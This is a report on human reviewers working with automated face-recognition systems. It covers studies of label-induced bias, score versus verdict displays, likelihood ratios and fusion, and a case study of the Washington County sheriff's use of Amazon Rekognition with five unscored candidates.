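| Instruction | Pairs | Right label | "Unresolved" | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the labels | Mated | 81% | 76% | 72% |
| Ignore the labels | Non-mated | 69% | 63% | 61% |
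| Check each pair | Mated | 85% | 74% | 66% |
| Check each pair | Non-mated | 70% | 69% | 48% |

Even students who were trying to ignore the labels did worse when the label was wrong. Among those who were checking the labels, a correct "different" label hardly helped with non-mated pairs, while a wrong "same" label lowered their accuracy by 21 percentage points. At a passport gate, that kind of error would mean missing an impostor whom the software had already accepted.

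A third group of 30 students had reason to trust the labels. They saw no wrong labels in the first two thirds of the task and received feedback after every answer in the first third. In the final third, where wrong labels appeared, their accuracy was 25 percentage points lower with a wrong label than with a right one for mated pairs, and 39 points lower for non-mated pairs. The 39-point figure is shaky because each student judged only one non-mated pair with a wrong label, for a total of 30 judgements.

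A wrong label might do harm by drawing attention away from the faces, which would reduce sensitivity. Or people might see the faces just as well but become readier to give the answer on the label, which would shift their criterion. To separate these explanations, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, gave 376 adults in Maryland a paper test with 12 difficult pairs, half of which showed the same person. They excluded 33 people who had misjudged pairs of celebrities. Of the other 343, 120 saw no labels, 120 saw labels that supposedly came from a person, and 103 saw labels that supposedly came from a computer. Each pair carried the label "same" for half of the people who saw labels and "different" for the other half, so the labels gave no information about the correct answer.

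| Label | "Same" on mated pairs | "Same" on non-mated pairs | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% | 1.39 | 0.16 |
| "Same" | 72% | 25% | 1.24 | 0.05 |
| "Different" | 66% | 17% | 1.38 | 0.27 |

The labels shifted the criterion, but the differences in sensitivity were within the margin of error. The confidence intervals are fairly wide, so the "same" label may have slightly reduced sensitivity. Labels shifted answers by nearly the same amount whether they supposedly came from a human or a computer, even though 18% of the people asked about other humans said that they did not trust them to identify someone, compared with 8% of those asked about computers.

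A shift in criterion can make people more accurate when the labels are usually right. If the labels in this test had always been right and people had reacted to them in the same way, they would have answered "same" to 72% of mated pairs and 17% of non-mated ones. That gives a d′ of 1.54, compared with 1.39 without labels. If the labels had always been wrong, d′ would have been 1.09. In neither case would people be better at comparing the faces, because the label would only push their answers in the right or the wrong direction. A test of human and machine together can therefore show higher sensitivity even though the human has only become more willing to agree with the label.

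### People aided by a system that is better than they are

The labels in these two studies were far less reliable than a working gate's, and they were wrong about randomly chosen pairs. A real system makes most of its mistakes on lookalikes and on people whose appearance has changed. Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*, therefore started with the output of a real algorithm developed at the University of Surrey. The algorithm made no mistakes on their test of 168 pairs, so they reversed its verdict on the pairs whose scores were closest to its threshold.

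Fifty-three people judged 84 pairs of faces without help, then another 84 with the system's verdict on the screen. The researchers told them truthfully that the system would be right 97.6% of the time, which meant two mistakes in 84 pairs. Their accuracy rose from 75.5% to 83.5% with the verdicts. A control group of 46, who had no help in either half, stayed at about 75%.

People did better with the system's verdicts, but they would have reached 97.6% by copying every one. An accuracy of 83.5% means about 14 mistakes in 84 pairs. Since the system made only two, people must have overruled it on about 12 pairs where it was right. They were also poor at catching its mistakes. When the verdict was wrong, their accuracy was about 5 points lower than without help on mated pairs and 15 points lower on non-mated pairs, although there were only two pairs of each kind. In a later experiment, the researchers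 made a system err only on the pairs that people found easiest, with unaided accuracy above 89%, and participants still often failed to correct the mistakes.

People seem to be able to tell whether a system is any good. Carragher and Hancock gave some participants a system that was right on 92.9% of pairs and others one that was right on only 54.8%. The better system raised accuracy from 76.6% to 84.0%, while the poor one left it at about 74%. The pattern was similar when the researchers said only that the system would be right on "most" trials. Suppose people copy the system's verdict on a fixed share of pairs and judge the rest alone. Users of the better system would then have copied it on about 45% of pairs. At that rate, users of the poor system would have fallen to about 65% accuracy, so they must have given its verdicts much less weight.

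Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024), in *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, examined whether trust explains why some people gain more than others from automated help. A group of 160 Americans judged 40 pairs of faces alone and 40 with automated verdicts that were 95% accurate. Their average accuracy rose from 82.2% alone to 91.3% with the verdicts. The 130 who said they trusted the system to help them had a median improvement of 10 percentage points, against 6.25 for the 30 who did not. The researchers also subtracted each person's confidence in their own ability from their trust in the system. People with a larger difference tended to achieve more of their possible improvement, with a moderate correlation of 0.32.

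The system was so accurate that accepting all its answers would have beaten the average participant, so more trust was almost bound to improve accuracy. The result doesn't show that trusting people knew when to trust the system. Trust is calibrated when people rely on a system as much as its accuracy warrants, which ideally means relying on it more for some pairs than for others. People would also need to know how accurate they are without help, and these participants judged that poorly. Their confidence in their own face matching had no significant relation to how well they did alone. On average, they expected to get 64% right without help and got 82%.

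A verdict alone can't help people adjust their trust from one pair to the next, because every "same" looks alike, but a score might. Carragher and Hancock tested this by adding a number between 0 and 1 to the verdict, such as "0.75 (same)", and explaining that the threshold was 0.50. The two wrong verdicts had scores of 0.45 and 0.55, closer to the threshold than any others, so people could use the scores to identify exactly the pairs that needed a second look. The accuracy of the 48 people who saw the scores improved from 76.2% to 86.6%.

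People who saw both verdicts and scores gained 10.4 points, compared with 8.0 for people who saw only verdicts, and the difference is not statistically significant. The published confidence intervals are compatible with the added score causing anything from a loss of about one point to a gain of between five and six. The score may have had no effect, or it may have helped enough to matter to a passport agency.

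### Score or verdict when few pairs are mismatched

In most of these experiments half the pairs were mismatches, but very few travellers carry someone else's passport. People tend to miss more mismatches when mismatches are rare. In *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches*, Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024) cite earlier work in which people missed nearly 50% of mismatches when these made up a tenth of the pairs, compared with 25% when they made up half. Their own experiments compare showing a score with showing a verdict when mismatches are rare.

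The researchers assembled 160 pairs of men's faces whose ethnic mix matched that of London, 16 of which showed two different men. The pairs were hard to judge, and people in a pilot test got an average of 64% right. A real algorithm made no mistakes on the set, and the researchers, unlike Carragher and Hancock, left its output unaltered. They told participants that about 10% of pairs would be mismatches and that the system had been over 99.9% accurate on earlier faces.

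The participants, all Londoners recruited online, each saw every pair twice in succession. They first rated the pair without help on a scale from 1 (definitely different) to 6 (definitely same), then rated it again with the system's output shown. In one experiment, 54 people saw a score between 0 and 1 and knew that 0.5 was the threshold. In the next, 56 people saw only "match" or "mismatch".

Both groups became much better at distinguishing matches from mismatches once they saw the system's output, and they improved by about the same amount. Nobody reached 100%, though anyone could have by copying the system. Both groups leaned towards answering "same", as one would expect when nine pairs in ten show the same person, but people who saw only verdicts leaned further. They therefore made more mistakes on the 16 mismatches, which matter most at a border.

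The difference in criterion also showed in the first ratings, which people gave before they saw the output for each pair. In the verdict group, these ratings shifted noticeably towards "same" within the first 40 pairs and levelled off about halfway through. The shift was slower and smaller in the score group. Mueller and colleagues suggest that people come to expect a match after a long run of "match" verdicts, whereas people who see scores remember that some matches are less certain than others.

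Stewart and Kukucka propose that users record a decision before seeing the score, which is the order Mueller and colleagues used. If their explanation is right, a recorded first judgement isn't fully independent, because output from previous cases has already influenced it. An agency that wanted an independent first opinion might have to get it from someone who doesn't see the output at all.

### Did the verdict create the bias?

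Mueller and colleagues ran the experiments one after the other and did not randomly assign people to see a score or a verdict, so the groups may have differed from the start. The system's output changed the criterion in both groups, and the size of this change did not differ significantly between them, but the overall level of the criterion did differ.

In another of their experiments, 111 people who knew nothing of any system judged the same pairs after rating how similar each pair looked. Their criterion did not differ reliably from that of the verdict group's first ratings, while the score group leaned less towards "same" than they did. The verdicts may therefore have done no harm. With so many matched pairs, people may drift towards "same" anyway, and the scores may have held them back. If so, a designer would still have reason to show the score, because it would counter this existing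 tendency rather than one created by verdicts.

The evidence on confidence is stronger, because it compares pairs within each group. Mueller and colleagues measured how far each rating moved after people saw the output, as a share of how far it could have moved. If *r*₁ is the first rating and *r*₂ the second, the change is

(*r*₂ − *r*₁) / (6 − *r*₁) for a move towards "same"

(*r*₂ − *r*₁) / (*r*₁ − 1) for a move towards "different"

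Someone who goes from 4 to 5 has used half the available room and gets 0.5, while someone who goes from 5 to 6 has used all of it and gets 1.

In the score group, ratings changed more when the score was further from the threshold, with correlations of 0.68 for mated pairs and 0.63 for non-mated ones. In the verdict group, the correlations were close to zero. A bare "match" raised people's confidence by about as much for a borderline pair as for an obvious one. Mueller and colleagues describe the verdict group as relatively overconfident on the pairs whose scores were closest to the threshold, and they recommend always showing the score.

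On this set of faces, however, the system was right about every pair, including the borderline ones, so the extra confidence was in correct verdicts. Overconfidence would do harm only if some borderline verdicts were wrong, as can reasonably be expected of any real system. The experiment included no such errors, so it can't show that people who see scores catch more of the system's mistakes. Carragher and Hancock did include such errors and found no reliable benefit. But they recorded only "same" or "different", so their results would not show a change in confidence that left the answer unchanged.

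### Why the margin is worth showing

The theory behind showing scores is that two observers do best together when each conveys how strong its evidence is, so that the stronger evidence can count for more. With only a verdict, the person making the check can't see how strong the system's evidence is.

Suppose a system makes 30 mistakes on 1,000 pairs. Five are among the 900 pairs whose scores are far from the threshold, and 25 are among the 100 whose scores are close to it. A reviewer who sees only verdicts can't tell the two groups apart. If the reviewer is generally less accurate than the system, the best policy is to accept every verdict, which leaves all 30 mistakes uncorrected. With scores, the reviewer can accept the 900 clear verdicts and study the other 100. If the reviewer judges 85% of those correctly, the total drops from 30 mistakes to 20. The reviewer also saves time, which matters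 to an officer who may have to watch up to seven gates at once.

The benefit disappears if the reviewer is no better than the system on the difficult pairs. If the reviewer gets 70% of those 100 right, the total rises to 35. This is a real risk because pairs that are hard for the system are often hard for people too. Carragher and Hancock found a correlation of 0.56 between the algorithm's scores and human accuracy on mated pairs, and a much weaker one of −0.27 on non-mated pairs. An officer will therefore often struggle too when a genuine traveller gets a low score, but may sometimes easily spot an impostor whom the software nearly accepts.

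### From a raw score to a likelihood ratio

A similarity score is not a probability, and rescaling it doesn't make it one. Mueller and colleagues' algorithm produced raw scores from about −0.1 to 1, with a threshold of 0.3. The researchers stretched and squeezed the scale so that the threshold fell at 0.5, which they thought people would find easier. If *s* is the raw score, the number on the screen was

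0.5 + (*s* − 0.3) / 1.4 for scores above the threshold

(*s* + 0.1) / 0.8 for scores below it

A raw score 0.07 above the threshold appeared as 0.55, while one 0.07 below it appeared as about 0.41, so the second pair looked further from the threshold than the first. Participants adjusted their confidence in the right direction, but that does not show that they adjusted it by the right amount.

One way to give the number a fixed meaning is to convert it into a likelihood ratio, which is the share of mated pairs that receive such a score divided by the share of non-mated pairs that do. Suppose an agency tests its system on many pairs of known identity and finds that 1% of mated pairs and 0.02% of non-mated pairs score about 0.55. The likelihood ratio is 1 / 0.02 = 50, so the score is 50 times as common when the two images show the same person as when they show different people.

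To get from there to the chance of a match, a reviewer also needs the odds before the comparison:

odds after the comparison = odds before × likelihood ratio

In Mueller and colleagues' test, nine in ten pairs showed the same person, so the odds of a match before any score was seen were 9 to 1. A likelihood ratio of 50 would raise them to 450 to 1, a probability of 99.8%. If a detective instead compares a photograph with 100 people, one of whom is certainly the person in it, the odds for each start at 1 to 99, and the same likelihood ratio raises them only to 50 to 99, a probability of 34%.

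The table extends the example to two other scores from this imaginary system, whose threshold is 0.5. A score of about 0.80 occurs in 10% of mated pairs and 0.001% of non-mated ones. A score of about 0.45 occurs in 0.4% of mated pairs and 2% of non-mated ones.

| Score | Likelihood ratio | Chance of a match if 999 pairs in 1,000 are mated | If 9 in 10 are | If 1 in 100 is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 10,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 99% |
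| 0.55 | 50 | over 99.9% | 99.8% | 34% |
| 0.45 | 0.2 | 99.5% | 64% | 0.2% |

A score of 0.45 would give the verdict "different". That would almost certainly be right in the detective's case, but almost certainly wrong at a border where one traveller in a thousand is an impostor.

The same reasoning applies to a plain verdict. According to Carragher and Hancock, the European border agency requires gates to accept fewer than 0.1% of impostors and reject fewer than 5% of genuine travellers. A gate at those limits gives "same" to 95% of genuine travellers and 0.1% of impostors, so its "same" has a likelihood ratio of 950. Its "different" has a ratio of about 0.05. If 100 of every 100,000 travellers are impostors, the gate stops nearly all of them, along with about 5,000 genuine travellers. After a month, an officer watching the gate will have learned that a rejected traveller is nearly always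 genuine. The score would help the officer tell travellers who narrowly failed from those who look nothing like their passport photo.

A likelihood ratio is simple to calculate, but the test data it requires are hard to collect. Scores near or above the threshold are rare among non-mated pairs, so an agency needs a very large test set to measure how often they occur. In the example, 10,000 non-mated pairs would yield only about two with a score near 0.55, and one more or fewer would change the ratio considerably. The test pairs must also resemble the pairs the agency checks in practice, because scores vary with the photographs and the people in them. A ratio measured on recent passport photographs would be wrong for old ones or for stills from a shop camera.

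Readers could also take a likelihood ratio of 50 to mean that a match is 50 times as likely as a mismatch, which is true only if the odds were even beforehand. In the detective's case, a mismatch is still about twice as likely as a match. An agency that knows its own odds could use them to calculate a probability and show that instead, but it would have to keep those odds up to date. None of the experiments described here showed people a likelihood ratio, so its effect on their judgement is unknown.

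### Averaging separate judgements

An agency can collect the reviewer's and the machine's judgements separately and combine them with a formula, rather than showing the machine's output to the reviewer. Researchers call this fusion. The machine's output can't influence the reviewer's judgement of a pair if the reviewer answers first and never revises. Because each judgement counts for half, the reviewer also can't overrule the machine outright.

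Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the power of partnership*, worked out when this helps. They reused the answers of 73 people, including 27 forensic face examiners and 32 students, who had rated 84 pairs of faces from 1 (sure they show the same person) to 5 (sure they show different people). The machine gave each pair a distance, which is larger for less similar faces. The researchers rescaled the distances to the range of the human answers, then averaged the human and machine ratings. If the machine's distances ran from 20 to 120, for instance, a distance of 45 would be a quarter of the way along and become a 2. Averaged with a human rating of 4, it would give 3.

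They measured accuracy as the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen mated pair is rated more likely to be a match than a randomly chosen non-mated pair. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The machine alone scored 0.947.

Averaging a person's answers with the machine's helped less as the gap between their accuracies grew (correlation −0.90). The average still tended to beat the machine alone when the person's AUC was as low as about 0.855, which was 0.092 below the machine's. Two judges of similar ability who make different mistakes can correct each other, and the average keeps a confident answer from one when the other is unsure, but a much weaker judge mostly adds errors.

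| Method | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Machine alone | 0.947 |
| Machine averaged with every person | 0.962 |
| Machine averaged only with people within the limit, otherwise machine alone | 0.969 |
| People in the best possible pairs, without the machine | 0.973 |
| People in random pairs, without the machine | 0.946 |

Averaging the machine's judgments with each person's raised mean performance, but about a quarter of the combinations did worse than the machine alone, and the worst scored 0.874. The selective rule removes most of that risk. The best human pairs did about as well as the selective rule, but an agency would have to test everyone in every combination to find them.

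Phillips and colleagues repeated the analysis with 184 people and a different test of 20 pairs. The machine scored 0.958, and people could score up to 0.188 below it and still help. Averaging the machine with everyone gave a mean of 0.944, below the machine alone, while the selective rule reached 0.975. The limits of 0.092 and 0.188 differ so much that an agency would need to test its own staff and software before adopting either. The researchers also evaluated each limit on the same answers they had used to find the best one, which makes the selective rule look somewhat better than it would with new reviewers.

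The 2025 analysis used machines from 2015 and 2017. Its 84 pairs come from the same test that Carragher and Hancock used in a 168-pair version, and the newer Surrey algorithm made no mistakes on those 84. If a machine already separates every pair, averaging its scores with a person's cannot improve the result and may make it worse. Averaging is also unlikely to add much on the images that governments collect, because modern systems make so few mistakes on them.

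Fusion can help more where current systems still fail, such as with identical twins and poor footage. Whether people can improve the results depends on how well they judge those same images. An agency can find that out only by testing reviewers on the pairs its own system gets wrong.

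## Five results and no score: face search in Washington County, Oregon

Mueller and colleagues recommend always showing the score, but by 2019 the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, showed its deputies none. A deputy who searched the county's booking photographs for a suspect got five faces, however weak the resemblance.

The office used Rekognition, a face-matching service from Amazon's cloud computing division, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Chris Adzima, an information systems analyst at the office, loaded about 300,000 booking photographs going back to 2001 and built the search page himself. Until then, deputies had shown a suspect's picture to colleagues, hoping somebody would recognise the face.

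### Accounts of the screen from 2017 and 2019

Adzima (2017) published the code for his first version that June in an AWS blog post, *Using Amazon Rekognition to Identify Persons of Interest for Law Enforcement*. The code limited each search to five faces and passed each face's similarity score to the page that displayed the results. His code for a phone app also handled searches that found nobody, though the office told WIRED magazine that no users had received the app by 2019 (Marshall, 2019, *Washington County Facial Recognition*). When staff searched for a man who had left a hardware store without paying, they got "four hits with more than 80% similarity". A list could therefore be shorter than five, and at least some staff knew the scores.

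In November 2017, Route Fifty's *How One Law Enforcement Agency Is Using Facial Recognition to Identify Suspects* described face searches that returned up to five ranked matches, each with a similarity above 50%. In June, Route Fifty had reported a minimum of 80%.

The accounts from 2019 differ from both. Early that year the office's spokesman said, in Gizmodo's *Defense of Amazon's Face Recognition Tool Undermined*, "We do not set nor do we utilize a confidence threshold." Washington Post reporters spent two days with the office in March. Their article, published in the Daily Herald as *How Amazon's facial-recognition technology is supercharging local police*, described searches that always returned five possible matches and no confidence figure. Adzima told them he had dropped the percentages. He had also made the system return five faces every time, because deputies who got no results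 wondered whether they had done something wrong.

His explanation implies that an earlier version did return empty results, so the office probably changed the display between the 2017 and 2019 accounts, though the exact date is unknown. The accounts may also differ partly because people saw different displays. In the hardware store case, a deputy emailed the picture to Adzima, who ran the search and may have seen scores that the deputies' page never displayed. Scores were still available to someone, because one of the office's presentation slides included a correct identification with a score of 96.03%.

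### What five faces leave out

*About-Face*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, calls the county's display an unrestricted candidate list, which it describes as a ranked set of matches returned however low their scores are. If the county's list was still ranked, deputies could tell which face had scored highest. But without the scores, they could not tell whether it had scored much higher than the others, as with the eight names in the search for Marcia.

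With one photograph per person in the gallery, at least four of the five faces in every search are of the wrong person. Deputies ran more than 1,000 searches in 2018. If every search returned five faces, at most a fifth of the faces deputies saw could have been the right person. If half of the people they searched for were also missing from the gallery, at most a tenth could have been.

The gallery held about 320,000 booking photographs, according to the office's reply to WIRED, in Marshall. That is roughly the total expected if the jail had added one photograph per booking, at about 19,000 bookings a year. If so, a man booked three times could take up three of the five places. The repetition would help a deputy to recognise him if he was the right man, but if he merely resembled the suspect, the deputy might treat the three pictures as separate pieces of evidence, although all three came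 from the same resemblance.

A search for somebody who had never been in the county jail also produced five faces. Adzima told SiliconANGLE (2018) that he could identify people with a high level of certainty "if they've been in our jail", but nothing on the 2019 screen helped a deputy judge whether someone had been. The office also let deputies run searches on dead bodies, unconscious suspects and people who refused to give their names, some of whom may never have been in the jail. A system with a threshold could have returned no faces for those who hadn't.

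Adzima did add a purple "scanning" animation, which deputies watched on the screen while a search ran. He had modelled it on television police dramas, and it had no function.

For training, deputies received the office's policy and a short slide presentation by email. One slide showed that a search with O. J. Simpson's mugshot had returned a white man with a beard, as a reminder that a human has to interpret the results. Most deputies could probably reject that candidate without training. Strangers who look like the suspect are harder to reject, and White and colleagues found that even passport officers who reviewed such lists for a living were no better at these cases than novices.

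### Amazon's 99% threshold

Amazon had advised police to use the software quite differently. The advice became prominent in 2018, after the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used Rekognition to compare pictures of all 535 members of Congress with a set of mugshots, and it wrongly matched 28 of the members. Amazon replied that the default threshold of 80% is wrong for public safety and that it recommends 99% where accuracy matters, as summarised in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition*.

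If 80% is the default, it applies to any customer who does not set a threshold. The office said it did not set one, which is hard to reconcile with getting five results for every search. Since deputies had received empty results before Adzima changed the system, somebody had probably lowered the threshold to zero or close to it.

Amazon's advice was inconsistent. In another statement about the ACLU test, it told police to use a threshold of "at least 95% or higher". Its documentation allowed thresholds below 99% when a larger set of candidates is useful, such as for missing persons. POGO accused the company of recommending high thresholds in public while privately encouraging police to use lower ones for investigations. When Gizmodo asked about Washington County, Amazon said that a police client who ignored the 99% threshold was not using the software irresponsibly. Andy Jassy, then head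 of AWS, claimed in CRN's *AWS Bans Cops From Using Rekognition For One Year* that the vast majority of police departments followed the company's guidance. But the one police client Amazon had acknowledged by early 2019 did not follow it, and Amazon would not tell Gizmodo whether it tracked the thresholds its clients used.

A 99% threshold would have removed some of the office's successes, including the correct match that scored 96.03%. Adzima's blog post describes three more successes. A man who posted pictures under a false name on Facebook came back as "close to 100%", so he would probably have stayed on the list. A man who used a stolen credit card scored above 95%, so he may or may not have stayed. For the hardware store, Adzima says only that all four hits scored above 80%, and staff chose one of them because he looked familiar. A satisfied user picked these cases, so they show that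 a strict threshold would sometimes have removed the right person, but not how often.

After the Post asked Amazon about its guidelines, the company added that officers should manually review all matches before detaining anyone, and that a search "shouldn't be used as the sole determinant for taking action". Manual review can't replace a threshold, because a threshold keeps weak candidates off the screen, while review depends on a deputy noticing that they are weak. Washington County's deputies had to do this without seeing the score. The problem was clearest with police sketches, which deputies told the Post they could also use for searches. Biometric Update's *Oregon police using Amazon facial biometrics with suspect sketches and dead bodies* quotes an Amazon spokesperson who called the sketch search an experiment and expected reviewers to "pay close attention to the confidence of any matches",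 which the deputies' screen did not show.

### The argument for always returning leads

The office said in its defence that it had never treated the results as matches. Its spokesman told Gizmodo that they were leads, and that its policy did not let investigators take enforcement action on a lead alone. The office had already said, in POLICE Magazine's *ACLU Demands Amazon Stop Providing Facial Recognition Tool to Law Enforcement* (2018), that it confirmed every match by another method. On this view, a deputy spends a few minutes checking a wrong face, but a crime could go unsolved if the right one is left out.

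Adzima also had a practical reason. He told Route Fifty in June 2017 that the face with the highest score was usually not the one that mattered. If the right person is often in third or fourth place, a system that reports only very high scores will often miss him, especially when the probe is a poor still from a shop camera.

This is a good argument for a low threshold but a weaker one for hiding the scores, because a deputy who sees scores of 97, 71, 70, 70 and 69 can still look into all five faces. Hiding the scores might have kept deputies from fixating on the top face, but Adzima did not give that as his reason. It is also not a reason to return five faces for every search. Adzima said that was done because blank results confused deputies, but a line of text confirming that the search had worked might have solved that problem.

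The defence also assumes that the later checks are independent of the search. In the hardware store case, a detective looked up the man's name on Facebook and found a picture of him in the same hoodie that the thief had worn. That was strong evidence, because the software had compared faces and not clothes. Adzima's team also noticed "many facial similarities" in the picture, but these added much less, because the software had picked the man for his resemblance to the thief, and a wrong candidate would have looked similar too. Marc Brown, a public defender in Oregon, told the Post that once officers have a name from the computer, they stop asking who committed the crime and look for evidence to support the computer's answer.

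It is harder to establish how much police checked leads in practice. In one case, a detective got a possible match by searching with footage of a woman who had taken an $11.99 tank of welding gas from a hardware store. Police flagged her licence plate, and three months later deputies stopped and handcuffed her. She said she had needed the gas to fix her car, so the lead seems to have been right, but a wrong lead that passed the same checks would have led deputies to handcuff the wrong person.

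### Why the error rate is unknown

The only test with a published result came before deputies had the system. A detective sent Adzima's team 20 pictures of people whose identities he knew but they did not. The team searched for each one, picked the face they thought matched best, and were right in 15 cases (75%). With so few pictures, the true rate could be anywhere from about 53% to 89%. Adzima does not say whether the other five searches ended in no identification or in a wrong one, which could put an innocent person in the gallery under suspicion.

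Robert Rookhuyzen, a detective who had run several dozen searches, also told the Post that the tool helped about 75% of the time. That figure was his impression, and a search can help without identifying the right person.

The office did not require deputies to mention a face search in their arrest reports, and Rookhuyzen said it preferred to keep people guessing about its methods. Officials credited the software with dozens of arrests, but the Post's records request turned up only nine case reports that mentioned it. Both deputies and public defenders said nobody had challenged an arrest over a mistaken match. The lack of challenges is weak evidence of accuracy, because defendants can't challenge a search they don't know about.

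The amount of use is uncertain. Willamette Week's *Amazon Sold Powerful Facial Recognition Software to the Washington County Sheriff* (2018) cites emails that put it at up to 20 searches a day, but the figure of 1,000 searches a year is equivalent to fewer than three a day. According to Biometric Update, more than 150 officers shared the searches made in 2018, or roughly seven each. Few of them can have run enough searches to learn how often all five faces were wrong, even if someone had told them the outcome of every case.

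Independent tests of the software could have filled part of the gap, but by spring 2019 Amazon had not submitted Rekognition to NIST's benchmark. Amazon argued that the test did not suit a cloud service and said it was redesigning parts of the system to participate.

### The end of the program and Amazon's present terms

The county's searches ended for reasons that had little to do with how the results were displayed. *We are implementing a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition* announced Amazon's one-year halt on 10 June 2020, during the protests that followed the police killing of George Floyd. Amazon hoped that Congress would use the time to pass rules. The Washington County Sheriff's Office ended its program the same day, citing concerns from Amazon and from residents, particularly communities of color worried about bias. It decided not to look for another supplier. The office's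 *Summary of WCSO and Jail policy changes with public interest or impact* uses softer wording, describing the program as "suspended" indefinitely, though the office also rescinded its face recognition policy.

Amazon extended the moratorium until further notice in May 2021, Reuters reported in *Amazon extends moratorium on police use of facial recognition software* (2021). Its scope has been in dispute since. After the FBI disclosed in 2024 that it was using Rekognition, Amazon replied that the ban covers only face comparison by police departments in criminal investigations and that Rekognition has many other functions, according to Computer Weekly's *Amazon defends facial-recognition tech sale to FBI despite moratorium*. A former employee has alleged in a British lawsuit that Amazon sold the face-matching service to UK police. Amazon denies it, and Biometric Update had not verified the documents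 behind the claim when it published *AWS says it's keeping its word on cops' use of Rekognition*.

AWS's service terms, updated in May 2026, keep the moratorium and exempt searches for missing persons. They also contain rules for law enforcement agencies that use face comparison in criminal investigations, which suggests that Amazon expects some agencies to fall outside the ban on police departments. Before such an agency acts on an identification in a way that could affect someone's civil liberties, a trained person must examine the evidence independently and make the decision. The agency must also tell the public how it uses the system and train its staff to interpret the results. The rules set no minimum score and do not require agencies to show staff the scores.

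## How the length of a candidate list changes what reviewers find

Washington County's deputies got five faces from every search, while SARI, the system Italian police use, always returns 50. *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages* (Naser, Tessitore and colleagues, 2026) describes how SARI compares a probe with more than 10 million images and ranks the candidates from most to least similar, each with a similarity percentage. Officers go through all 50 before they decide whether anyone matches.

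The usual measure of missed matches makes longer lists look better. *Accuracy and fairness of facial recognition technology in real-world, low-quality police images* uses a version in which a search for someone in the gallery fails if that person ranks outside the top R places or scores below the threshold. Raising R can reduce failures but can't add any. The measure doesn't account for the reviewer, who has to reject more lookalikes on a longer list without also rejecting the right person.

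### Eight candidates from a passport database

Even a list of only eight faces is hard to review, as White and colleagues found with passport photographs. The students in their first experiment judged 45% of lists correctly when the applicant was an adult, but only 39% when the applicant was a child between 6 and 13. The children's earlier photographs had been taken about six years before on average, compared with almost ten for the adults, but children's faces change faster. Half the lists contained no photograph of the applicant, so someone who always answered "not there" would have scored 50% without catching any fraudsters.

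The students spent about ten seconds on each list, so haste may explain some of the errors. In the second experiment, the researchers gave everyone up to 18 seconds per list. They compared 48 untrained people with 24 passport officers who reviewed such lists as one of many checks, and with the seven specialist examiners.

| Group | All lists judged correctly | Right person found when listed (estimate) | "Not there" when absent (estimate) |
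|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained people | 47.6% | 51% | 44% |
| Passport reviewers | 48.1% | 49% | 47% |
| Facial examiners | 69.1% | 67% | 71% |

The last two columns are estimates calculated from the overall accuracy and criterion that White and colleagues report for each group, on the assumption that they based the criterion on correct picks from lists with the applicant and all picks from lists without. The estimates match the published differences to within about two percentage points. Examiners found the right person 18 points more often than the other groups, and their error rate on lists without the applicant was 25 points lower.

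On these estimates, passport reviewers picked a stranger on about 53% of lists that did not include the applicant, and examiners on about 29%. When the applicant was on the list, all three groups were about equally likely to say "not there". The examiners did better because they picked the wrong face less often, by 20 percentage points. White and colleagues suggest that the examiners' expertise may lie in noticing differences between faces. It could come from training, feedback or natural ability, since people who are good at the task may be more likely to stay in the job. Years of service were unrelated to accuracy among both reviewers and examiners.

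Few people who use face search have comparable training. Stewart and Kukucka's *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* cites a US government report finding that only 5% of the FBI agents who used face recognition had completed formal training in it.

### What happens when the list grows

White and colleagues tested only one length. Heyer, Semmler and Hendrickson (2018), in *Humans and algorithms for facial recognition*, varied the length, first with inexperienced reviewers and then with experienced ones. When the list had 100 faces, both groups found the right person less often, picked a wrong person more often, took longer and were less confident.

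With longer lists, correct picks fell while wrong ones rose, so reviewers had become worse at telling the right person from the others. If they had only become readier to pick someone, both would have increased. Response times suggest how this happened, since reviewers tended to reach correct answers quickly, while those who searched without success went on to guess, often wrongly. A longer list gives a reviewer more faces to check before reaching the right one and more wrong faces to guess from.

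Moderate increases in list length may do less harm. The fingerprint examiners in Dror and Wertheim's first experiment missed about 28% of the true prints on lists of both 10 and 20. They had to record a decision on every print, so they couldn't stop searching halfway through and guess.

Evidence on very short lists is mixed. Naser and colleagues summarise two studies by the same researchers that compared lists of ten faces with single pairs.

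| Study | Task | Right person found | Stranger accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | One list of ten | 88% | 23% |
| Earlier | One pair | 81% | 22% |
| Later | One list of ten | 71% | 37% |
| Later | One pair | 85% | 15% |

In the later study, pairs look better on both counts, but the error rates for strangers aren't directly comparable because a list of ten gives a reviewer ten chances to accept a stranger instead of one. If people accepted each of ten strangers independently 15% of the time, they would accept at least one on 80% of lists, but they did so on only 37%. Either people judge each face more strictly in a list, or the strangers in the pairs were unusually close lookalikes. An agency that split a list of ten into ten separate checks could therefore end up with more false matches.

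### Multiplying the two chances

For a search to identify someone in the gallery, the software has to put the person on the list and the reviewer has to find them there. If *p* is the chance that the person is on the list and *h* is the chance that the reviewer then finds them, the chance that the search succeeds is

*p* × *h*

In a benchmark search of 1.6 million mugshots, White and colleagues' algorithm put the right person among the top eight about 90% of the time. According to the estimates above, passport reviewers found the right person on about half the lists that included that person. Heyer and colleagues found that reviewers get fewer hits on lists of 100, but the size of the drop in this example and the software's success rate at that length are both assumptions.

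| List | Person is on the list | Reviewer finds a listed person | Search succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 faces | 90% | 50% | 45% |
| 100 faces | 97% (assumed) | 45% (assumed) | 44% |

The longer list includes the right person in seven more searches out of 100 but produces slightly fewer identifications. To break even, reviewers would have to find at least 46.4% of the people listed. In general, a long list produces more identifications only if

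*h*(long) / *h*(short) > *p*(short) / *p*(long)

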